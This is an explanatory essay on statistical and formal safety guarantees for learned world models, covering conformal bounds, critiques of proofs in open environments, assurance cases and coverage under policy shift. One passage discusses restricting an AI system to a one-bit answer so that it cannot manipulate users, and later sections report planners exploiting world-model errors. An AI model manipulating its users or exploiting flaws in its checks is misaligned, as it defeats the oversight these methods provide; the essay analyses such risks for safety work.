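Someone who only wants to know how often the shuttle fails can ignore the model and count failures. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, the formula Kalra and Paddock used. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. So zero failures in n trials give a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n.

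After a million failure-free miles, the limit is three failures per million miles. The record supports "under one per million" with only the 63% confidence mentioned in the first section, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of completing a million without a failure. The 63% is how often vehicles with that failure rate would fail the test, not the probability that the vehicle is safe enough.

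This bound is closely related to conformal prediction. If a town uses the largest of its n calibration errors as its margin, and the stops are independent with no tied errors, the chance that its true miss rate exceeds p is also (1 − p)^n. A miss here is an error in the predicted stopping distance that exceeds the margin, which may or may not lead to a collision, whereas the record of trials bounds the rate of failures themselves. A clean record is therefore more direct evidence, but it applies only to the shuttle as tested, and a planner can't use it to choose between plans.

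Miles are also rarely independent samples. A fleet that drives through one mild winter has sampled only one winter, however many miles it covers.

If the trials are exchangeable but not independent, only a weaker statement holds. Before the trials begin, the chance that the first n will succeed and the next will fail is at most 1/(n + 1), since a single failure is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places. This bound may be useless once the results are known. In the previous section's example of exactly one error on every thousand-step trip, the errors are exchangeable and the bound is one in a thousand, but after 999 correct predictions the next is certain to be wrong.

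### From one step to a whole trajectory

A planner needs its world model to be right for a whole sequence of steps. Suppose the shuttle's model predicts its position at each of the next 20 steps, with 90% coverage at each step. If all the misses fall on the same trips, the model is right throughout on 90% of trips. If they are spread over different trips, ten steps are enough to put a miss on every trip, so the model is never right throughout. From the coverage at each step alone, the developers can conclude only that the share of trips without a miss is between 0% and 90%. If misses at different steps were independent, that share would be about 12%.

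The union bound adds up the miss rates, as the first section did with doubts about assumptions, and works in every case. For 90% coverage of the whole trip, the 20 miss rates can add up to at most 10%, or 0.5% per step. The developers therefore need 99.5% coverage per step, which requires at least 199 calibration trips. With exactly 199, they have to use the largest error they saw at each step.

Alternatively, they can score each trip by its largest error across the 20 steps. The rank argument then applies to whole trips, and 99 calibration trips are enough for 90% coverage. They can't treat the 1,980 step errors as separate cases, because errors at neighbouring steps are related, but the trips themselves may well be exchangeable. The drawback is that every step gets the same margin. Models usually become less accurate the further ahead they predict, so a margin wide enough for the last step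 will be needlessly wide for the first.

### Learned dynamics and world models

In the past two years, researchers have applied these methods to models that learn how a robot or vehicle moves. The papers differ in what they treat as random and which quantity they cover, and both choices affect how much a reader can conclude about safety.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) combine coverage with a worst-case proof. They train a neural network to predict a system's next state, put a conformal margin around each predicted state over multiple steps, and use a verifier to check whether any state within the margins is unsafe. The random elements are the starting state and the system's motion. The margins cover the distance between the true and predicted states over the whole run. The method assumes that starting states come independently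 from one distribution, that the policy stays the same after calibration, and that the system can observe its full state.

Ma and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 trajectories, aimed for 90% coverage per trajectory, and had the verifier check 2,000 more trajectories. In a simulated task where a cart has to keep a pole upright, they could verify their policy for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five methods they compared it with gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of those methods also did well with simulated drones, but mostly because the drones had learned to stay in place. The researchers tried both the union bound and a score for the whole trajectory that gives each step its own weight. The two gave nearly the same results in most tasks, because the errors stayed about the same size from step to step.

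The final bound on the probability of staying safe is the product of three numbers: the share of the 2,000 trajectories that the verifier approved, minus about 0.03 for sampling error; 0.9 for coverage; and 0.95 for confidence in the sample. Even if the verifier approves every trajectory, the bound is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. The guarantee for the cart therefore allows up to a 17% chance of failure within 2.5 seconds.

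The theorem also has a gap, because it assumes that coverage holds for *every fixed starting state*, while conformal prediction provides coverage only on average over starting states. By the impossibility result above, no distribution-free method can provide more with finite margins when the states vary continuously. The gap has little effect, because bounding the probability of staying safe requires only average coverage. The risk is at most 3% from sampling error, 10% from leaving the margins and 5% from an unlucky sample. These add up to 18%, so the probability of staying safe is still at least 82%.

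In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) treat the planning problem as random. Each problem has its own obstacles, start and goal, and they assume that all problems come independently from one distribution. For each calibration problem, they measure the furthest the real system strays from its predicted path at any moment, across all plans that the model predicts would succeed. Conformal prediction turns these maximum deviations into a margin, and the planner enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by that margin. Because each measurement covers all the plans that the model considers successful, the guarantee applies to whichever one the planner picks.

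One test of this used a simulated drone in random gusts, with a neural network that had learned from flights without wind. With a target of 90%, every plan the planner returned brought the drone to its goal without a collision. Without the margin, about 55% of plans for the same problems succeeded.

Natraj and colleagues write that theirs "is not a per-task guarantee", so the failure rate may be much higher on a cramped course than on an open one. The theorem strictly applies only if calibration uses the worst of all possible plans for each problem. Nobody can try every plan on the real system, so they used the worst of ten for each of 100 calibration problems. They also count success only among problems for which the planner found a plan, whereas the theorem averages over all problems. Failures could therefore be more common among the plans actually used, as with the agent in the first section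 that adopted few of the changes it considered. If the planner found plans for half the problems, up to 20% of those plans could fail.

Sometimes the covered quantity is a probability. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use world models to predict from camera images the chance that a vehicle will be safe a certain number of steps later. They sort the predictions into bins and, for each bin, bound the difference between the average predicted chance and the share of cases that turned out safe. With a target of 95%, the bounds held in 96.2% of tests for a simulated racing car, 96.1% for a cart with a pole, and 98.5% for a small physical car. The average bound for the racing car was 0.09, so a predicted 90% chance of staying on the track would typically mean a chance between 81% and 99%.

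The randomness comes from repeatedly drawing groups of cases from a bin whose contents are fixed. The theorem therefore covers the average error in another group from the same bin. It doesn't cover the prediction for the particular bend the car is approaching, and a bin may mix easy bends with hard ones.

The covered quantity is harder to interpret physically when a world model works entirely on images. Such a model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) calibrates the divergence between the latent state the model predicts and the one it computes from the next real image. The paper scores each trajectory by its largest divergence and assumes that the calibration trajectories and the new one are exchangeable. The robot then chooses actions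 that should work even for the worst prediction within the calibrated limit.

The method was tested on a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, with surfaces of varying friction. The method reduced failures from 44% to 13% when a safety filter could override the robot's actions. In another experiment, where the robot chose among several candidate actions, success rose from 35% to 70%.

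No theorem connects the coverage to these figures. During training, Seo and Bajcsy penalize predictions beyond the limit rather than forbid them, so the robot prepares for an approximation of the worst case. The limit also applies to latent states rather than to the egg itself. If the compression discards the oil on the spatula, the model can predict the next latent state perfectly and still mispredict where the egg will go.

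The calibration was nevertheless useful for choosing the limit. In a simulated car with random disturbances to its position, the safety filter missed 7% of the unsafe states and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. Halving the calibrated limit made the filter miss 27% of the unsafe states, and doubling it made the filter flag 73% of the safe ones.

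## The case that open environments allow only degrees of confidence

Every guarantee discussed so far depends on an assumption about the environment. For example, the road's friction has to stay within the range the modellers wrote down, or the next stop has to be exchangeable with the calibration stops. Some critics think nobody can adequately support such assumptions in an open environment, where things the modellers left out can affect the result, and conclude that guarantees don't apply there at all. Many engineers who assess safety-critical systems do accept proofs, but as one kind of evidence for a judgement they can hold only with some degree of confidence.

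### Why a good fit doesn't prove a model right

Around 1990, American agencies were using computer models of groundwater to assess whether a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would contain nuclear waste safely. Such models were often called verified or validated in published work. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, because natural systems are never closed.

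A system is closed if the stated premises include everything that bears on the conclusion, as in a mathematical proof. As an example of an open system, Oreskes and colleagues describe somebody who plans to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the writer is out because of a death in the family. The plan was sincere, but it did not allow for this.

Groundwater models are incomplete in technical ways. A modeller needs to know how easily water passes through the rock throughout the modelled area, but can measure this only in some places. The measurements usually cover much smaller volumes than the blocks in the model, which may be metres or kilometres across. Drilling enough holes to measure every block could change how the water flows. Even the data rest on assumptions. One is that the minerals have reached chemical equilibrium with the water, but many rocks show signs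 that they haven't.

A model can also fit the data for the wrong reasons. Suppose the shuttle's true friction coefficient is 0.4 and its true brake delay is 0.2 seconds, so it needs 14.7 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A model with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a delay of 0.455 seconds predicts the same distance because its two errors cancel. Repeating the test at that speed would never reveal the errors. At 20 metres per second, however, the model predicts a stopping distance of about 50 metres, but the shuttle needs 55.

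A failed prediction therefore shows that something in a model is wrong, though not always what. Successful predictions make the model more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied, but they don't show that it is right, just as finding the writer at home doesn't show that it is raining. "Confirmation is a matter of degree," Oreskes and colleagues write, and they expect their argument to apply to many AI models too.

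Evidence from practice also supports this case. Hydrologists often tune a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. The model typically does badly on the test, so the modellers adjust it again, which turns the test data into more tuning data. A review of five studies that compared older predictions with later outcomes found that none of the models had predicted accurately. In several cases, the tuning data covered too short a period to include the full range of conditions. Five is a small sample, and a cautious margin might have covered some of the errors, but the result is a good reason not to trust a model just because it fits the past.

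The argument is mainly against claims that a model is true. The US Department of Energy had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oberkampf and colleagues use a definition that covers only how accurate a model is for its intended uses, so it already allows for degrees. Rykiel (1996) describes a similar confusion in ecology, where some authors considered validation essential, others impossible, and others thought that a model could only be invalidated.

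Much of the objection doesn't apply to a conditional guarantee, because such a guarantee doesn't need a unique model. Modellers who can't tell which of the two shuttle models is right can allow every friction value from 0.4 to 0.5 and every delay from 0.2 to 0.455 seconds. The worst case at 20 metres per second is then about 60 metres, which is longer than necessary but safe. The objection still applies to the ranges themselves, because the tests can't show that they contain the true values. If oil sometimes lowers the friction to 0.3, tests on a clean road will still match the model, however many are run.

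### Missing rules for bodies and societies

One critic of guaranteed safe AI argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols with stated rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that its landing software would not fail because of bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so by that estimate even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

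The critic's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that it can't make anything harmful, somebody would have to predict what any given sequence does in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, which was close to the limit at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation looks even harder to model, since nobody knows who will end up reading a chatbot's answer, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. The critic expected AI to help find proofs, which it has since done, but saw little sign that it would soon supply the missing models and measurements.

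One defender replied that science does have the rules, because the known laws of particle physics and gravity cover everything in ordinary life. Others answered that engineers can't work out friction or turbulence from those laws, so they use different approximations for each problem and often rely on measurements. The second point matters more for building world models, because a complete set of laws is of little use if nobody can calculate from them what a virus will do. A measured friction coefficient, like the properties of the rock at Yucca Mountain, can be confirmed only by degree.

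A better reply is that a model can support a proof without being precise, as long as it errs on the side of caution. One of the framework's authors suggested screening viruses without simulating a body. A model would check whether each protein the virus carries could help it enter a human cell by interacting with any protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus would be classed as unable to infect anyone. Because this test overapproximates the ways a virus could infect someone, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

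This reply removes the need to simulate 36 trillion cells. But it assumes that a dangerous sequence has to enter cells this way, and the critic had already mentioned that somebody could instead insert the sequence into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The model would also have to be right about every pair of proteins.

Safety in an open environment only requires a measure of uncertainty to be large enough, not perfect. But the measure also has to allow for events the modellers haven't thought of, and they can't check whether it does.

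The critic accepts that a guarantee can refer to probabilities but doubts that this helps with the most serious threats. A proof that a DNA machine makes a weapon at most 1% of the time would be little use, because one failure is enough and some people will try to cause it. The shuttle has no such opponent, so a 1% bound is more useful there. The critic also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need almost as much modelling as one with nearly 100%. That may be true for DNA, but it isn't for braking, where a rough range of friction values already gives a useful bound.

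Defenders of proofs also point out, as Dalrymple and colleagues did, that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects proofs and trusts tests. But weak assumptions in other strategies don't make the assumptions behind a proof any better founded.

Bridges, the defenders' usual example, support both sides. A proof assistant could check that a new design follows the engineers' established rules, but those rules rest on more than a century of measurements, successes and collapses. The proof would therefore justify only as much confidence in the design as engineers already have in the rules, and that confidence grew by degrees.

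### Closed domains and open dangers

Another critic, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework, objects to the way its advocates argue. They have in mind closed, well-understood domains that exclude things like natural language when they discuss whether proofs are feasible, but they argue that proofs are important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. The critic admits that different people often make the two arguments. The critic also thinks it absurd to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and would like to see a demonstration. Finally, the critic finds the framework's plans for runtime monitors hard to reconcile with having a guarantee.

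The framework author who proposed the virus test largely accepts the first half of the criticism. In this author's view, the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their behaviour averages out across a large population. But many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of problems, and secure software for critical infrastructure would reduce the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do.

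Narrowing the claim this way removes the inconsistency. Advocates now have to show that protecting grids and software would reduce the risks from AI enough to matter. The critic thinks better software security would be excellent but isn't really an AI safety agenda. Others in the discussion disagreed, because a developer can't keep control of a powerful model if someone can steal a copy.

The same author also says that the approach is meant for AI systems that might be able to manipulate the people who use them. A sceptic asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology. The proposed design tries to avoid needing one by requiring the AI system to give a solution with proofs that it is the only correct one. The system's only choice is then whether to answer or refuse, so it can pass on at most one bit of information, which is very little to manipulate anyone with. It could still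 pass on a thousand bits over a thousand requests, and most jobs don't have a single correct answer. For those jobs, the designers could limit how much choice the system has. The design makes the environment less open by restricting what the system can do in it, and that restriction is unworkable for an AI system that has to hold conversations.

Engineers use a similar approach for vehicles. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a "dependability perspective", which requires developers to understand almost completely how a system works and what could go wrong. From this perspective, nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model that a car builds with machine learning, but engineers can surround the learned software with a simple guard. One such guard is automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new cars and light trucks by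 September 2029. It needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and a model of how vehicles move. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

The guard may brake harshly or needlessly, and might cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a third system with its own learned model, which might change lanes early to avoid a doubtful object. This system only has to make emergency braking rarer, so graded evidence may be enough, and nobody has to prove that it keeps the car safe. A car with several guards for different settings must also recognize which setting it is in. That probably requires machine learning again, though the task is much simpler than modelling the whole road.

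### Failure rates too low to test

Assessors can base their judgement on testing as well as proofs, but for the most demanding systems, testing can supply only a small part of the confidence they need.

Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours, so testers who run one copy until it fails should expect to wait 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, they should still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

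Testers normally repair software as they find faults, so they might hope to predict its future failure rate by extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the failure rate they required, assuming ten inputs a second. Testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even then, they would have to assume that the trend continued far beyond the observed range.

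A Bayesian calculation gives a result on the same scale. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a system's failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. If the rate is constant and the system then runs for T hours without failing, the assessor's probability that it will survive another t hours is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t).

After a year without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of running for a second year without one. The probability of failure in the next ten hours falls to one in a billion only when T is about 10 billion hours, which is Butler and Finelli's figure again. An assessor who wants to reach that level sooner needs some other reason to think that the failure rate is low.

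Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined three possible candidates for those other reasons: reliability growth models, calculations based on a system's structure, and the argument that its developers followed good practice. Each has limits. Combining them lets an assessor support a claim of higher reliability, but not high enough to solve the problem for complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, although it also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

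The same results can also support an argument for proof. A NASA page that Butler curated concludes that developers of life-critical systems must use formal methods because nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate. This is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that a proof achieves that rate, since a 1% doubt about the assumptions would outweigh it. Butler and Finelli write that no experiment can show whether formal verification or several separately written programs would work better at this level of reliability, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning.

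Some systems may also be safe enough with less reliable software. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing before release can't establish the safety that avionics requires, but questions whether the software itself has to be so reliable. A shuttle that moves at walking pace past a school, with an attendant who can stop it, could tolerate more software failures than an airliner.

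### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 for combining proofs, tests and judgement in one safety case. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), recommends building the argument from five types of block, each with its own conditions, because free-form arguments leave too much room for error. Every step should be deductive as far as possible, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Most of the uncertainty then lies at the bottom of the argument, where people judge whether their evidence is good enough to support a claim about the world.

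For the shuttle, the top claim might be that it always stops before the line during its summer service. This follows deductively from three other claims: the friction coefficient is at least 0.4, the brake delay is at most 0.2 seconds, and the software commands the brakes 15 metres from the line. A proof can establish the software claim, provided the computer runs the software correctly. Workshop measurements support the delay claim, and a road survey supports the friction claim. Nobody can deduce July's friction from a June survey, so the assessors have to decide how much weight to give it.

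Assurance 2.0 uses *confirmation measures* for this, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). The basic idea is to compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the surveyors found good grip everywhere. That is strong evidence if they went out in all weathers, because they would probably have noticed a slippery road, but weak evidence if they measured on one dry afternoon, when a road that is dangerous in the rain would also have passed.

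The method also requires a negative case, in which people look for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might be wrong, and try to answer them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes the aim as a justification so thorough that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". This standard depends on which doubts people can think of. A town that has never imagined its shuttle towing a trailer could meet the standard and still be wrong, so the objection of Oreskes and colleagues still applies.

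Assessors can attach a probability to each claim and calculate one for the whole case. But Bloomfield and Rushby say that these numbers mean little in absolute terms and that assessors should use them only for comparisons, such as whether a second road survey would help more than a second brake test. They also argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. Assurance 2.0 therefore gives reassurance about the system as a whole, even though individual steps of the case may be conditional guarantees.

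Even a precise probability of failure would describe the assessor's knowledge. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the true probability of a dangerous failure, which is usually unknown, from the probability an assessor assigns it from the evidence. A road survey, for example, changes the assessor's probability but not how slippery the road is.

### How much a second check adds

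Suppose a town considers 1,000 world models for shuttles and expects 900 of them to be adequate and 100 to have a serious flaw. A brake engineer audits them for the town and approves every adequate model, but also 20 of the flawed ones. Of the 920 models she approves, 20 are flawed. Her approval therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is adequate, but it reassures the town by reducing the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 2.2%.

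Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the check = odds before × P(approval if adequate) / P(approval if flawed).

The odds that a model is adequate start at 9 to 1. An adequate model is five times as likely to be approved as a flawed one (100% versus 20%), so approval raises the odds to 45 to 1.

The town then hires a second engineer with the same record. If the engineers' mistakes are independent, the second engineer approves only 4 of the 20 remaining flawed models, and the doubt falls to 0.4%. But if both engineers trained in a warm country, and 18 of the 20 flaws concern frost, which neither of them thinks about, then 18 flawed models remain even if the second engineer catches the other two. The doubt is still 2%, and a third engineer with the same training would not lower it.

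A mechanic who tests the brakes on frosty mornings might do better. Suppose this test passes every adequate model and misses half of the flawed ones, whatever the flaw. By itself, it is much less reliable than an engineer's audit, but after the first audit it cuts the number of undetected flawed models from 20 to 10.

| Checks passed | Adequate models | Flawed models | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
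| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One engineer | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Two engineers with independent mistakes | 900 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Two engineers who both overlook frost | 900 | 18 | 2.0% |
| One engineer and the mechanic | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

In experiments, programmers have made shared mistakes of this kind. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 versions of a program written to the same requirements and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

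Shared mistakes can also be too rare to notice in tests but common enough to matter. Butler and Finelli imagine a system that takes a vote among three versions, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Anyone who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but say it is hard to show how much diversity helps in a particular case.

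The town's calculation also depends on estimated miss rates. If the first engineer misses 60 of the 100 flawed models instead of 20, her approval reduces the doubt only to 6.3%. The town could measure her miss rate by planting flaws in a set of models and counting how many she misses. With enough models, this would give a statistical bound on how often she misses flaws like the planted ones, but the test can't include kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of.

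## Does coverage survive a change in how the system acts?

Critics of guarantees worry mostly about surprises from the environment, such as oil on the road, but developers can also invalidate a statistical guarantee by giving the system a new policy. Conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, and a new policy can change which cases come up.

Suppose the network that predicts the shuttle's stopping distance also takes brake pressure into account. During calibration, a cautious policy drives the shuttle and brakes hard at only one stop in ten. The developers then install a faster policy that brakes hard at half its stops. The road, the brakes and the network stay the same, but hard stops, where the network makes larger errors, are now five times as common.

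Suppose the 99 calibration stops include 89 gentle ones and 10 hard ones, and every hard stop has a larger error than every gentle one. For 90% coverage, the margin is the 90th smallest error, which is the smallest of the ten hard-stop errors. A new hard stop has a 1 in 11 chance of falling within that margin. Half the stops under the new policy are hard, so gentle stops contribute 50% to coverage and hard ones about 4.5%, for a total of roughly 55%.

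Planning with a world model almost always changes how the system acts, because the point of planning is to find better actions than the ones in the record.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore the guarantee when the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and outcomes doesn't. Its method, weighted conformal prediction, uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is a case's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For the shuttle, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for a gentle stop and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a hard one.

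The ordinary proof ranks the errors and relies on each of the n + 1 cases being equally likely to be the new one, given the cases in no particular order. After a change of policy, the chance that a given case is the new one is proportional to its likelihood ratio, so the method weights each case by that ratio. The new case's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The margin is the smallest error for which the cases with errors no larger than it carry at least 90% of the total weight.

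In the example, the gentle stops have a total weight of 49.4, the ten hard stops 50, and a new hard stop 5. The new stop and the worst calibration stop together make up just under 10% of the total, so the margin is the second-largest hard-stop error. The margin is the same if the new stop is gentle. The error on a new hard stop falls within this margin with probability 9/11, which brings overall coverage back to about 91%.

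Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA aerofoils, sampling the test cases so that their inputs differed from the calibration cases in a known way. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

### A robot's world model under a changed policy

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, October 2026) applied this to a learned world model. The model, which had already been released and was left unchanged throughout, predicts what a robot arm's camera will show after an action. The data were 192 single-step transitions from 15 episodes in which a real arm picked up, pushed or folded things.

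They ranked the transitions by how far the action moved the arm. They then drew calibration cases mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones, on which the model tended to make larger errors. In the strongest shift, the largest movements were 20 times as likely in the test as in calibration. Each run used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws. The table gives average coverage over 50 runs, with a target of 90%.

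| Strength of shift | Ordinary method | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, clipped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Developers usually don't know the true weights. Mittal and Gupta estimated them by training a classifier to distinguish the old policy's cases from the new policy's. If the training data has equal numbers of both and the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of coming from the new policy, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The classifier needs only the situations and actions, so developers can train it before they know any outcomes under the new policy.

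The repair made the prediction sets wider, increasing the average margin from 0.94 to 1.28 under the strongest shift. The results also varied more between runs, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determined them. The effective sample size, which measures this concentration, fell from 500 to 73. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

A common way to deal with extreme weights is to clip them. When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at 5, the effective sample size rose to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8%. They explain the loss with a theorem. Let Q be the distribution of cases under the new policy, and Q̂ the distribution for which the estimated weights would be exactly right. Then

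coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂),

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The method achieves its target under Q̂, and moving from Q̂ to Q can lower the probability of coverage by at most this distance. If the shuttle's developers think the new policy will brake hard at 40% of stops and the true figure is 50%, the distance is 10 percentage points and the guarantee drops from 90% to 80%. Clipping raised the distance in the robot experiment from 0.9% to 18.7%, so the theorem promised only 71.3%.

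Mittal and Gupta could calculate these distances because they had constructed both distributions. A developer with a real new policy would have to bound the distance some other way. The paper gives a bound based on how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. Under the strongest shift, however, this bound guaranteed only 66.5% coverage, while actual coverage was 90.9%.

The experiment shows clearly how far coverage can fall when the policy changes. It is weaker evidence that the repair would work in practice, because no new policy controlled the arm. The calibration and test cases came from the same 192 transitions, so the physics could not differ between them. The classifier's task was also easy, because it had a single input and its formula matched the way the shift was made.

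### What the repaired guarantee still assumes

The repaired guarantee depends on four main assumptions:

- The dynamics are unchanged, so the same situation and action lead to the same distribution of outcomes. This fails if pedestrians start to hesitate in front of a shuttle that brakes late. It can also fail when the physics is constant. If human drivers collected the data and braked gently whenever they felt ice that the camera can't see, the recorded hard stops all happened on good roads, and the new policy's won't.
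- The old and new actions overlap. Whatever the new policy might do, the old one must have had some chance of doing, because otherwise the ratio is infinite. A planner that always picks one exact brake pressure has no finite ratio to a policy that spread its choices over a continuous range.
- The prediction covers one step. Over a sequence of actions, the ratios multiply, so if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 actions, the weight is about a million. Even for a single prediction later in a trip, developers have to correct for the different situations the new policy has led to.
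- Coverage is an average over situations and calibration samples. In the shuttle example, the 91% combines 100% for gentle stops with 82% for hard ones. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) offers a guarantee for the particular calibration set a developer has, but the developer must aim for a higher level of coverage to get it.

Mittal and Gupta checked parts of their algebra in the proof assistant Lean, but Lean can't check whether a robot's surroundings respond to a new policy as they did to the old one.

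The guarantee also covers only the error in image features. The true features can fall within the margin even when the model is wrong about whether the gripper is holding a cup, as with the fried egg in the earlier experiment.

### When a planner picks the best-looking plan

A planner typically uses the world model to rate many plans and keeps the one that looks best. Suppose each plan has an independent 1% chance of a wrong rating, and wrongly rated plans always look better than the rest. If the planner compares 1,000 plans, the chance that all the ratings are correct is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The planner therefore picks a wrongly rated plan more than 99.99% of the time, even though the model rates 99% of plans correctly. With 100 plans it would pick a wrongly rated one about 63% of the time, and with ten plans about 10%.

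The example is deliberately harsh. If the wrong ratings all fell on the same 1% of planning problems, the planner would pick a bad plan on only those problems. A wrong rating may also be too low, in which case the planner doesn't pick that plan. But developers who don't know how the errors are related can only add up the miss rates. To keep the total at or below 1% for 1,000 plans, they need a miss rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per plan, which requires at least 99,999 calibration cases.

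Reweighting can also require many calibration cases. If the planner draws its 1,000 candidates from the old policy, the likelihood ratio for the plan it chooses can be as high as 1,000. At that ratio, the new case weighs as much as 1,000 average calibration cases, and a finite margin at 99% coverage requires about 99,000 calibration cases. The worst-plan margin that Natraj and colleagues used for motion planning also accounts for the planner's choice, but needs fewer calibration cases.

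Real planners exploit errors in their models. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. As the standard planner searched longer, the model became more confident even though the plan got worse.

According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), planners that follow a world model's gradients can drive it into states that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a planner can also exploit the model's errors without leaving the training distribution, by concentrating on rare actions for which the error happens to make the predicted outcome look better. A test for unfamiliar inputs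 would therefore miss some cases.

As a practical defence, developers can retrain the model on the trajectories that the planner produces, or check whether a plan's actions are consistent with the movements the model predicts. They can also keep the search close to the robot's usual actions, which, according to *Back on Track* (2026), reduces the planner's exploitation of the model without eliminating it. These defences provide only reassurance, because none bounds the error of the chosen plan. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves an error bound, but only for one prediction step and for the planner's first candidates. Once the planner uses the results to refine its search, the bound no longer applies directly.

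### Assuming a limit on the shift

Reweighting requires developers to know how the cases will change. If they know only roughly how much the cases will change, they can widen the margin to cover every change up to that size.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measures the shift by a divergence, a number that is zero when the old and new distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. One option is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. For the shuttle's change from 10% to 50% hard stops, it is 0.9 × 0.44² + 0.1 × 4², or about 1.8. To keep 90% coverage under every shift of that size, the developers need a margin that covers about 99.5% of stops under the old policy, and setting that margin takes roughly 200 calibration stops.

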